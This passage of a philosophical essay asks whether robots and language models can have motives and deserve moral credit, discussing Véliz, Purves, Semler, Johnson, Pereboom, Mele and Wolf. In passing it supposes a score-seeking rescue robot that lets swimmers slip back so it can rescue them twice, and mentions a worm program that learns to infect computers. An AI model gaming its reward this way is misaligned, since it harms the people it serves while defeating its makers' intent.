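Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a struggling woman's groceries. The woman's struggle would give a human a reason to help, but Véliz says that for the robot it is only an instruction. The robot has no desires and doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so it cannot want to relieve them. On her account, a reason has to matter to the agent, and an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason".

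Véliz predicts that the values of a machine without feelings will be mere items on a list, perhaps ordered by numerical weight. This closely fits the reason-guided robot designed by Baum and colleagues, which works from a ranked list of rules. Véliz would say that the robot's moral judge has given it well-organised instructions, but that the swimmer's danger is still not a reason for the robot.

Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it one way or another. This contrast is less convincing now that anyone can change what a language model does by typing an argument, and the model may reply with an objection. Véliz could answer that the argument is just one more instruction. But then responding to persuasion no longer shows that something acts on reasons rather than instructions, and her case depends entirely on machines' lack of feeling.

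Véliz also has the practical worry that if people start blaming algorithms, the companies and programmers behind them may escape responsibility and take less care. That is a good reason to hesitate before calling a machine a moral agent, but it doesn't affect whether the machine has a motive. The tyrant who sends a robot to fetch his enemy would be responsible for the torture even if the robot had motives of its own.

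### The soldier who kills only lawful targets

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, ask what follows morally if machines cannot act for reasons. They write about autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision each time. According to a blog post about the paper, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they found two faults in earlier objections to such weapons. The objections concerned defects that engineers might fix, such as poor targeting, and they often applied equally to driverless cars, which most people welcome.

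Purves and colleagues offer two objections of their own. The first is that moral decisions require judgement that nobody can reduce to rules. They can cite Mill, who thought human affairs too complicated for rules of conduct that need no exceptions. The second is that a machine cannot decide *for the right reasons*, even if it decides as well as any human.

Purves and colleagues argue that machines cannot act for reasons on either of two accounts of what that involves. On Donald Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason acts from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On the other account, the agent must take some fact to count in favour of the act, either by believing that it does or by finding that the fact stands out when she considers what to do. Purves and colleagues say that machines have none of these attitudes. If they are right, a machine can do nothing with moral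 worth in Markovits's sense.

To show why this matters, Purves and colleagues describe a sociopathic soldier who joins a just war of defence, perhaps because he loves following orders. He takes no pleasure in killing, and he obeys the rules about sparing civilians and limiting force. But he never treats the harm he does as a reason against doing it. They also describe a racist soldier who has always wanted to kill people of a certain ethnicity, and whose country is then invaded by a state where most people are of that ethnicity. He too kills only lawful targets. They expect readers to find something wrong with sending either man to fight, and they argue that deploying an autonomous weapon is like deploying the sociopath.

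The examples draw on just war theory, which requires a state to have a just cause and to fight because of it. Dombrovszki (2021) points out in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that Purves and colleagues extend this demand to each soldier's decisions in battle. To show that an aim can change an act, Purves and colleagues borrow a case in which somebody gives Mary flowers. The gift is generous if the aim is to cheer her up, but spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous.

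Ross would reply that the two gifts are the same act, one done from a good motive and the other from a bad one. Scanlon could add that what disturbs us about the sociopath is his character, or what he might do next. By stipulation he keeps to the rules, but readers may still worry about what he would do if his orders were unclear. The racist is a poorer model for a machine than the sociopath, because the racist has a bad motive and the machine supposedly has none.

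Purves and colleagues call their objection to autonomous weapons *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against using them but can be outweighed. If the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers, for example, it might be right to use them. They accept the odd consequence that their objection applies to an intelligent landmine, which would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary one, which chooses nobody. They allow that the intelligent mine would still be an improvement in another way if it could tell soldiers from civilians.

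A driverless car may also have to make a choice that kills someone. Purves and colleagues reply that people build cars for peaceful purposes and that a car would seldom face such a choice, whereas a weapon would routinely choose whom to kill. If that reply fails, they are willing to extend their objection to cars, since they think any machine that makes life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high standard.

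Dombrovszki finds the reply about cars unconvincing. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so he would compare only the accidental killings of civilians, and he thinks cars and weapons differ only slightly in that respect. He also doubts that a soldier needs the right intention as long as the commander has it. He adds that armies *want* machines that resemble the sociopath, because they want machines that follow orders precisely.

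*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) also concludes that the argument is unsound. After making that argument with a third author, Purves and Jenkins tried a different approach with Skerker. Their paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, bases its objection on the rights of the people whom the weapon attacks. It argues that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, and that a commander cannot pass that permission on to a machine that cannot understand the value of a life.

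Neither argument transfers easily to a rescue, because the swimmer has given up no right and saving him violates none. Suppose a sociopathic lifeguard pulls people out only because he likes following the pool's procedures. Few people would send him home if he were the strongest swimmer on duty. There is a similar asymmetry in the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics worry that nobody will be to blame when a machine kills wrongly. There may also be nobody to praise when one does something admirable, but Purves and colleagues, who call this a "merit gap", find it much less serious. That seems right, because someone about to be killed can demand a justification from the killer, whereas a swimmer has no complaint about being saved.

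Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that a machine without consciousness may lack capacities that people rely on in moral decisions, such as empathy. But a machine with the mental life needed for these capacities may also have moral standing, and then we have to ask whether we may create it to do our bidding. A robot that cared about the swimmers it guarded might have a claim not to be kept at that work for its whole existence.

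### Semler's agent without feelings

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team of philosophers and engineers who try to build a moral agent. They can't give it phenomenal consciousness, but they can give it anything else, including *access* consciousness, meaning that information in one part of the system is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. She argues that their robot could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.

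Semler's argument about action bears most directly on motives. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way, and Semler argues that none of these states has to feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this when she takes her passport to Zurich, but holding the belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she wants to write because she wants to share what she knows. These desires don't have to come with a feeling. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire *causes* pleasure, the pleasure must be something other than the desire. In her view, intending to do something mainly involves having a plan and working out how to carry it out.

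If she is right, Purves and colleagues would have to show that no machine could contain a state that does what a desire does, rather than simply say that machines have no desires.

Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents because they lack moral concepts. The concept of pain looks hardest for a machine that has never felt pain. Semler points out that people use a third-person concept whenever they think about somebody else's pain. A machine could have this concept and know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares someone without them to a blind woman who can identify colours with a device but cannot grasp the link between a colour and the calm it produces. Semler thinks Rodogno asks too much, because the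 blind woman surely has the concept of red and can learn which colours calm people and why.

For Semler, responding to moral reasons means noticing the morally important facts, counting them for or against an act, and deciding differently when they change. Imagine that Aleks can take a short way home and injure a bystander, or take a longer way and hurt nobody. He might notice the bystander and still give the injury no weight. To respond to it as a reason, he has to count it against the short way, but Semler doesn't think he needs to feel the pull that Véliz describes. People sometimes do what they judge to be right when they feel nothing or feel drawn the other way. Some object that nobody can reduce morality to rules. Semler replies that this is a complaint about how engineers program machines, and that a machine without feelings need not work from a rule book.

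Semler expects the most resistance on moral understanding. She adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's view that it is a set of abilities, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, putting it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Véliz holds that an agent must also know, at least to some degree, what pleasure and pain are like in order to imagine what others go through. She points to psychopaths, who can discuss morality fluently but feel no guilt or sympathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality but be bad moral agents, or that they may have other problems governing themselves.

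Semler also doubts that understanding depends on our own experience as much as Véliz supposes. Mel's ordinary sadness doesn't let her understand what depression is like, and people know why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they cannot imagine its suffering. But Semler admits that all these people have felt some pain, so the examples cannot prove that somebody who had never felt any would understand why causing it is wrong.

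Even with all four capacities, a robot without feelings might have no motive to act. People often help because helping feels good, or because they would feel guilty if they didn't. Semler answers that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for the sake of their own feelings. If some people help for another person's sake, regardless of how they will feel, then a robot could also be morally motivated without expecting to feel anything. It could want other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than a person, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. She accepts that something else would have to play the role that feelings play in humans.

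This reply is incomplete. A woman who goes into the water because she pities a drowning man isn't trying to make herself feel better, but her pity may still be what moves her to act. The rest of the dispute depends on what a desire is, and Véliz and Semler both appeal to the tradition of David Hume. Véliz takes from him the claims that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act and that moral action needs passions, which she understands as things the agent feels. Semler relies on what philosophers now call the Humean account, which identifies a desire by its role, together with beliefs, in producing action. A machine without feelings could have a desire in Semler's sense but not a passion in Véliz's.

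Semler doesn't think such an agent exists yet. She expects the four capacities to be difficult to build, and she calls her claim about moral understanding partly speculative because nothing now has moral understanding without consciousness. Her more cautious conclusion is that anyone who requires consciousness now has to explain what it adds. In *Equal Rights for Zombies*, Madva (2019) had already used ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific considerations to challenge a similar position, Neil Levy's claim that only access consciousness matters to moral responsibility.

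Besides feeling, a machine might lack distance from its own motives, which Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* is necessary for making a moral judgement. A person can ask whether anything she wants to do would be good, and the answer can change what she does. A machine that learns to maximise a fixed reward has no such distance from the reward, although Sparks sees no reason to rule out building one that does. The score-seeking robot cannot ask whether a higher score is worth having. That counts against its moral judgement, but it could still have a motive, just as a dog plainly wants a stick without ever asking whether the stick is worth fetching.

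### Agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders tried to define moral agency without referring to mental states, an approach they call "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted from outside, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a *moral* agent if it can cause moral good or evil. One of their examples is the search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives although the search is only a game to it. They call the dog a moral agent because it is a source of good, though they don't think it is morally responsible for anything.

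The fixed-rule robot probably fails their test because it cannot change its rule, while the reason-guided robot passes because it revises its rules in response to criticism.

Floridi and Sanders say that an agent is *accountable* for the good or evil it causes, but *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states. Véliz rejects this separation. She argues that morality is about evaluating agents, so calling something a moral agent already implies that we can hold it responsible. She also notes that tornadoes operate without human help. The comparison with machines is a little unfair, since a tornado cannot revise its own rules.

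A better objection is that Floridi and Sanders answer a different question. Semler agrees with them that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, but she still classes their account among the "highly revisionary" ones. Someone who asks whether a rescue robot is a moral agent usually wants to know whether it can deserve credit or blame, and Floridi and Sanders can't help with that because they leave out the states on which credit depends. Even after we agree that the dog in their example is a source of good, we can still ask what moved it, and they themselves say that it was playing.

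### Would acting alike in every situation be enough?

Suppose a machine would do exactly what a certain good woman would do in every possible situation. It would go into the lake whenever she would, talk to the swimmer as she would, and give the same explanation afterwards. Whether the machine also has her motive depends on how it produces this behavior.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that carries on a typed conversation by looking up everything typed so far in an enormous list and giving the reply stored there. Its programmers wrote all the replies in advance and included only sensible ones. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

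A rescue machine could work in the same way. For every possible history *h* of its sensor readings, a table would list π(*h*), the movement that the good woman would make next. If the sensors give one of ten possible readings each second, a ten-minute rescue has 10⁶⁰⁰ possible histories. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build such a table. But Block needed the table to be possible only in principle to show that the right behaviour does not guarantee the right kind of mind.

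His conclusion seems equally sound for motives. The woman's concern for other people affects what she does in countless situations. If she lost it, she would be slower to notice trouble, quicker to give up and rougher with the people she pulled out. Nothing in the table does this work. An engineer who erases one row changes what the machine does after one exact history and leaves everything else as it was. (The "situations" in a full match must therefore be outside circumstances. If they included tampering with the rescuer's insides, the machine would no longer match the woman.)

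A zombie duplicate of the woman would match her far more deeply. Its brain is organised like hers, so whatever functions as concern in her functions the same way in the zombie, and only the experience is missing. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why and offers compensation, and Semler sees no good reason not to hold it responsible. Véliz thinks it is unclear whether zombies have motives of their own. In her example, a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to stop because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moves for that reason.

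| What a motive is | Good woman | Her zombie duplicate | Lookup-table machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feeling that makes the agent will the act | Has her motive | Has no motive | Has no motive |
| A state that does a certain job inside the agent | Has her motive | Has the same motive | Has no such motive |
| A pattern of behaviour | Has her motive | Has the same motive | Has the same motive |

The zombie poses a difficulty for the view that a motive is a feeling. A motive has to *move* the agent, but the same physical events take both the woman and the zombie into the water, so it is hard to say what her feeling contributes. A defender of the view could answer that such a zombie is impossible, because a brain organised like hers would have to feel pity. But then a machine with the same organisation might feel pity too, unless feeling requires living tissue. Véliz suggests that only beings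 with biological bodies may be able to feel, since much of human emotion involves the body, as when the heart beats faster.

Someone watching from the shore could not tell which kind of match they were seeing. John Danaher argues in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020) that this shouldn't stop us from treating robots as we treat each other. His subject is moral status, meaning whether we can wrong a being. On the view he calls ethical behaviourism, a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves in roughly the same way as beings that we agree have it. He argues that nobody can inspect another being's experiences, so we have to go by what it does, even if there is more to a mind than behaviour. If we apply this to motives, we should credit the matched machine with the same concern as the woman.

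Jilles Smids replied in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) that the view is strongest as an inference to the best explanation. We believe that a crying child is in pain because pain best explains the crying. But then we should use all the relevant evidence, including how engineers designed a robot, what they intended and how its workings compare with human biology. Once we know about the lookup table, the best explanation of the machine's gentleness is that its makers copied a gentle woman. Danaher's defenders might say that evidence about inner workings ultimately rests on behaviour too, because scientists learned which brain processes go with fear by studying people who acted afraid. That is true, but such evidence can still overturn a judgement about a particular machine.

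Smids's argument can also support attributing a motive to a machine. If engineers examined a machine's internal workings and found a lasting state that functioned as concern across many situations, his method would give them better grounds for attributing a motive than its behaviour alone.

### Do language models want anything?

Existing machines fall somewhere between the lookup table and the zombie. Recent philosophical work has concentrated on language models, which learn to continue text and which engineers increasingly use to control other software and robots. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that some systems built on these models already have beliefs and desires, according to a wide range of theories of belief and desire. These systems are "language agents", such as the characters in a simulated town that researchers built in 2023.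 The program stores each character's observations, goals and plans as sentences, and a language model uses the relevant ones to generate the character's next action. One character whose stored goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party invited guests to it.

A stored goal like this combines with stored information to produce action, which is the job Semler gives to a desire. If the goal were about rescuing swimmers instead of the party, the system would be close to a reason-guided robot that keeps its reasons in English. Erasing the one sentence that states the goal would change what the robot does in many situations, so the objection to the lookup table doesn't apply.

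In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. This gives us a reason to doubt that a machine has motives, because a character's wishes need not belong to whoever or whatever plays it. The same model can write as a devoted lifeguard and, a moment later, as a bored one. If a robot rescues a swimmer because its character would, we might attribute the motive to the character, to the model or to neither. An actor who kept pulling real people out of a real lake would have some motive of his own, even if it was only to stay in the part. The question for a model is whether it has any stable aim behind the characters it plays.

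David Chalmers avoids this dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour lets us interpret it as having that desire, whether or not it is conscious. The term is convenient for describing a robot's goals, but the lookup-table machine would have quasi-desires too, so they cannot be enough for the kind of motive that earns credit.

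Studying a model's internal activity gives a better idea of what motives, if any, it has. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced this activity in one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line of one couplet, its internal activity represented possible final words, including "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line with a different ending.

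The model represented a result and chose its earlier words to reach it. That is much of what Semler means by an intention, though the plan covered only one line of verse. In Mill's terms, the experiment is evidence about intention but not about motive. Researchers might one day find that a rescue robot has a plan to save the swimmer, and confirm this by switching the plan off, without learning what moved the robot to adopt it.

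## Does it matter that someone else put the motive there?

If researchers did learn what moved a rescue robot to adopt its plan, their explanation would soon lead back to the people who made the robot. Many people think this is enough to deny the robot any credit, since it only did what somebody programmed it to do. But "programmed" can mean at least three things, and how much the robot itself contributed to the rescue differs greatly between them.

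### Remote control, written rules and training

An operator on the shore might control the robot's every movement with a joystick, including closing its grip on the swimmer's arm. The robot then contributes strength and buoyancy, much as a rope would, and any motive behind the rescue is the operator's. Buckareff similarly argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when somebody directly manipulates another person's decision, the resulting behaviour is no longer an exercise of that person's intentional agency. If this is true of a person with a mind of his own, it is even easier to accept of a robot controlled by a joystick.

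A designer might instead write a rule in advance, as with the fixed-rule robot, and let the robot act without an operator. The designer has decided what sort of thing the robot will do, but the robot still has to detect the shape and find its way there. Engineers would probably call it autonomous. According to *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016), engineers use this word for machines that perceive their surroundings, learn and act without an outside controller, while philosophers usually also require an ability to choose one's goals and act freely. The fixed-rule robot did not choose its goal and cannot reconsider it.

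Training can produce dispositions that nobody wrote. The makers choose a score or a teacher and a set of practice situations, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine until it does better. Afterwards they may not know exactly what it responds to. Dargasz, for example, could only offer a likely explanation of why her reason-based robot kept heading for the wrong stretch of shore. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) requires a moral agent to be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, and trained robots come closest to this. But makers can still influence what a robot does without controlling it, just as a mother may have greatly influenced what her grown daughter does at the lake, though she has no control over it.

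### Johnson's landmine

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that however independently a computer behaves, its behaviour carries the intentions of the people who designed it and use it. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions:

1. The agent has an inner state made up of mental states such as beliefs and desires, including an intending to act.
2. The agent's body moves.
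3. The inner state causes the movement.
4. The movement has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on somebody it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states, and she treats the intending to act as the most important of these states. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but John shoots her and Jack doesn't. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which Johnson attributes to his freedom. She admits this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some computers may also be non-deterministic, but she says nobody can know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally.

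Johnson doesn't conclude that computers are morally neutral. Unlike a stick, a computer is designed to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and it remains "poised" to do so when its designers are no longer there. Johnson calls this the computer's intentionality, meaning that it is directed at states of the world, and says that it makes the computer a moral *entity* though not a moral *agent*. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody meant to kill that child, but the mine exploded because its designers built it to respond to pressure and soldiers buried it in that field. Designer, artifact and user act together, and she wants moral evaluation to cover all three. The fixed-rule robot's rescue has the same structure, but its outcome is good.

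In an earlier paper with Thomas Powers, Johnson had been willing to call artifacts agents for practical reasons. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, reports that Powers and Johnson would distinguish a speed bump from a pothole, because both slow cars down but only the speed bump was meant to. They still held the people who gave an artifact its purpose, chiefly its designers, responsible for what it does. Brey thinks calling artifacts moral agents obscures how they differ from people, and prefers the term "moral factors".

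Johnson also imagines a program that learns. It searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and gradually discovers the most efficient way of getting in. In time, neither its designer nor its user can know precisely how it works. Johnson says this makes no difference, because the program still "learns as it was programmed to learn". People who release something they don't understand are taking a risk, and they should be careful about what they release.

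This argument is convincing about responsibility for harm, but less so about whose intentions the behaviour reflects. Johnson's program learns new methods for reaching a goal that its designer chose, but a trained machine may acquire a goal that nobody chose for it. The score-seeking robot might learn to let swimmers slip back into the water so that it can rescue them twice. Its makers' intentions would explain why it has a score, but not why it lets swimmers go, because the makers wanted people out of the water.

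Johnson's account has more trouble when the surprise is a good one. A company might train a robot to collect lost beach balls and accidentally give it a tendency to bring in anything struggling to stay afloat. One day the robot might save a child. If it drowned the child instead, we could blame the company for carelessly letting a machine it didn't understand loose among swimmers. But we would hardly praise the company for a lucky rescue that it neither intended nor took any trouble to bring about.

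Johnson also says that a program behaves of necessity once somebody has launched it. But if everything in nature happens of necessity, a human rescuer also acts of necessity, and the robot's origins seem less special.

### Plum, Ernie and Sally

Semler imagines an alien called TJ arriving on Earth, and asks whether our view of TJ's moral agency should depend on whether it was born, designed in a laboratory or conjured up by a magician. Philosophers of free will have long discussed similar questions about people. They ask whether anyone could be responsible for anything if *determinism* is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Compatibilists* think people could still be responsible in that case.

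Derk Pereboom's best-known argument against compatibilism concerns a man called Plum, who decides to kill somebody called White. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, summarises the four cases:

1. Neuroscientists alter Plum's brain as he is considering what to do, so that he reasons more selfishly than he otherwise would and decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at birth to reason selfishly much of the time, and this later leads him to the same decision.
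3. Plum's community brings him up to reason selfishly, with the same result.
4. Plum has no manipulators and no unusual upbringing, but he lives in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same decision.

In each case, Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He can respond to reasons, for example, and he approves of the desires he acts on. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when scientists have just altered his brain. He then argues that no case differs in a relevant way from the next one, so the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he decided.

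Alfred Mele's zygote argument gets there in fewer steps. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of her deterministic universe, so she can work out exactly which zygote to create in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who thirty years later does what Diana planned. The argument runs:

1. Ernie isn't responsible for what he does.
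2. Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. Ordinary people in a deterministic universe are therefore not responsible for what they do.

Ernie resembles a robot more closely than most of the Plums do, because Diana finishes her work before he is born. But neither argument applies only to machines. If the arguments are sound and determinism is true, the dutiful human deserves no more credit for the rescue than the fixed-rule robot. Anyone who praises the human but dismisses the robot *because of its origins* has to find a difference that separates both Ernie and the robot from the rest of us.

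In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) describe two main ways to resist such arguments. Philosophers can give a *hard-line* reply, accepting that the manipulated person is responsible, or a *soft-line* reply, agreeing that he isn't but pointing to a relevant difference between him and ordinary people.

Harry Frankfurt holds the most uncompromising view, writing that how freely people act does "not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead them to act. It depends on what is going on inside the agent around the time of the act. On this view, a robot with the right kind of inner organisation could deserve credit no matter who arranged it or why.

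Another of Mele's examples makes Frankfurt's view hard to accept. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he deliberately rid himself of his remaining doubts about cruelty. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and implants Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. Frankfurt's view implies that she is as responsible for killing George as Chuck is for his own killings.

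Michael McKenna softens the hard line in two ways. He suggests starting with the ordinary Plum, whose responsibility an open-minded person would not rule out, and reasoning backwards until we are equally undecided about the Plum whose brain the scientists altered. He also says someone like Sally is responsible for fewer things than Chuck, because Chuck is to blame for his character as well as his crime. By the same reasoning, a robot at the lake could deserve credit for a rescue but not for being the sort of robot that rescues people, while a woman who had worked for years to overcome her fear of deep water could deserve credit for both the rescue and the character behind it.

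John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think history matters. In their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they hold that people are responsible for their behaviour only if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is *their own*. People make the process their own by *taking responsibility* for it, which normally happens as they grow up. They come to see themselves as the source of what they do, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for it, and base this picture of themselves on evidence. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, classes Fischer's strategy as a soft-line reply, at least initially, because it implies that the agent is responsible in some manipulation cases and not in others. Plum has never taken responsibility for the process that the scientists set off in his brain, but Ernie may have taken responsibility for his way of deciding,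 as anybody else does.

This is demanding for a robot, but not obviously impossible. The fixed-rule robot has no picture of itself. The reason-guided robot changes its rules when its moral judge criticises it, but that is less than accepting that the criticism was fair. An engineer could not solve this by storing in its memory the claim that it is responsible for its rescues, because the robot would have no evidence for the claim. It would have to learn this by acting and seeing the results.

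In the newer reply, Turyn also distinguishes overriding an agent from shaping one. A fragile glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, but the packing *masks* its fragility by keeping it from breaking. Turyn argues that Plum likewise still has the ability to decide for reasons in Pereboom's first case, but the scientists mask it. Determinism masks nothing on this view, so Pereboom's argument fails at the step from the first case to the second. By the same reasoning, an operator who seized control of a reason-guided robot would mask whatever abilities it had, but the engineers who gave it those abilities would not have masked them.

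### Are people in the robot's position?

Human rescuers didn't choose what shaped them either. Evolution and upbringing formed the dutiful human's conscience long before she saw anyone in trouble. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, observes that nobody could control everything that formed their own personality, and that judges don't require this. To distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, a judge asks whether the person acted as an agent with goals, had alternatives, and controlled the act through their own intentions. List proposes the same three tests for AI systems. He also quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that each cell in a human body is a "mindless mechanism", so being made of mechanisms cannot be enough to rule out free will.

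One possible difference is that nobody *planned* the human rescuer. But De Marco and Cyr discuss Natalie, whom a strange electromagnetic storm changes overnight in the same way the psychologists changed Sally. People who excuse Sally will probably excuse Natalie too, though nobody planned what she did. Both women's values were replaced without any judgement of their own. De Marco and Cyr call theories that rely on this *bypassing* views. Other theories focus on the manipulator, and the cases show why neither idea is enough by itself.

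| Case | Did someone plan it? | Did it override earlier values? |
|---|---|---|
| Sally | Yes | Yes |
| Natalie | No | Yes |
| Ernie | Yes | No |
| Person with an ordinary upbringing | No, or only loosely | No |
| Robot trained from scratch to rescue | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Rescue robot that its owner retrains to ignore swimmers | Yes | Yes, if it had values |

Having the robot occasionally consult a random number would not make it any more responsible for its rescues. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, whose manipulators change her in the same way they changed Sally, but who has a real chance of killing a different neighbour or falling unconscious instead. She still doesn't seem responsible for the murder she commits.

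Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's ideas about an agent's history to argue against the view that robots can be morally responsible. They grant that engineers might one day build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise its own values. They still doubt that it would be responsible, because they think responsibility depends on how an agent acquired such capacities. In one of Mele's examples, an industrious philosopher called Ann acquired her values authentically, while her psychological twin was manipulated into having the same values. Mele counts only Ann as autonomous.

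This conclusion seems hasty when applied to a robot's first training. Ann's twin had a life and values of her own before anyone interfered. A new robot has no values to override, so it is more like Ernie or a newborn child. Retraining it years later to ignore the people it used to save would be closer to what happened to Sally.

Hakli and Mäkelä also tell a story that counts against their conclusion. A tyrannical soldier brings up his son to share his values, and the son becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question his aims, gives up almost everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether anyone could imagine a robot doing this. But a robot with all the capacities they grant could do the same. If it had examined what its engineers gave it and decided what to keep, its origins do not seem to count against it more than the father's training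 counts against the son.

Still, a maker can have much finer control over a machine than parents have over a child. An engineer can test a robot ten thousand times, reset it after each attempt and sell only the version that behaves as planned. To the extent that a planner's purpose diminishes responsibility, it does so more for such a robot than for a child. This robot is more like Ernie than a child is, and more like him than the robot that surprised the beach-ball company.

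### The rescuer who could not stay ashore

The standard examples in this debate nearly all involve murder. Suppose instead that Diana had created Ernie so that thirty years later he would pull a child out of a lake, and that he grew up kind and did it gladly. It is much less obvious that he would deserve no credit for the rescue than that he would deserve no blame for a murder.

In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf (1980) offers a reason for treating the cases differently. She holds that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can be responsible for it even if she could not have done otherwise, while someone who does wrong is responsible only if he could have. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, review the book in which Wolf developed this idea and describe her main example, another drowning case. A woman sees a boy drowning in the ocean and jumps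 in without deliberating. Given her character, she could not have stayed on the beach, because she understands the situation so well and her moral commitment is so strong. Wolf thinks the woman's inability to do otherwise is no reason to withhold praise.

Wolf rejects the idea that responsible people must be the ultimate source of themselves. That would require a person to account for her own self without end, which Wolf thinks is impossible. It would also require the power to act against every reason she had, which Wolf sees no point in wanting. Wolf thinks the freedom that matters is the ability to recognise what is right and act on it.

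Fischer and Ravizza hold that blame doesn't require the ability to do otherwise either. In their example, Joe pushes a child off a pier. Max has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would have made him do it if he had wavered. Joe never wavers, so the device does nothing, and he seems fully to blame although he could not have done otherwise. This counts against Wolf's claim about wrongdoing but not against her claim about the rescuer. Fischer and Ravizza agree with her that people can deserve praise for good acts they could not have avoided. But they say that if someone made Martha rescue a child by activating a device in her brain, she would deserve no praise.

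The reason-guided robot is more like Wolf's rescuer than like Martha with the device switched on. Its filter prevents it from swimming past a drowning person unless a higher-ranked reason applies, but on Wolf's view that necessity doesn't disqualify it from praise. If it can act for reasons without feeling anything, which sceptics such as Véliz deny, it might deserve praise even though its makers ensured that it would attempt the rescue.

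To deserve credit on Wolf's theory, a robot must also be able to recognise what is right. A robot that can notice a mistake in its moral judge's lessons therefore has a better claim to credit than one that accepts whatever it is told. The theory would also excuse a badly taught robot that could not have known better, so the same kind of training could leave a good robot with its credit and free a bad one from blame.

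De Marco and Cyr raise a difficulty for this asymmetry. Suppose the psychologists make Chuck as kind as Sally used to be, and he spends the next day on charitable deeds he would once have found unthinkable. Some philosophers with views like Wolf's say he deserves praise, but many people will judge that he deserves none, just as Sally seems to deserve no blame. This objection weakens the robot's claim less, however, because Chuck's kindness seems foreign to him on account of having replaced something else.

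### Who gets the credit if the robot gets none?

Even if the sceptics are right that the robot deserves no praise, there is what Purves and colleagues call a merit gap only if nobody else deserves it either. For most rescues, somebody does. An engineer wrote the rule about person-shaped objects because she knew that people drown in lakes. Councillors voted for the money, and a technician came out in the rain to replace a battery. We can credit each of them for what they did and why, without deciding whether the robot is an agent. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) also considers whether people and robots could together form a collective agent that is responsible for what it does.

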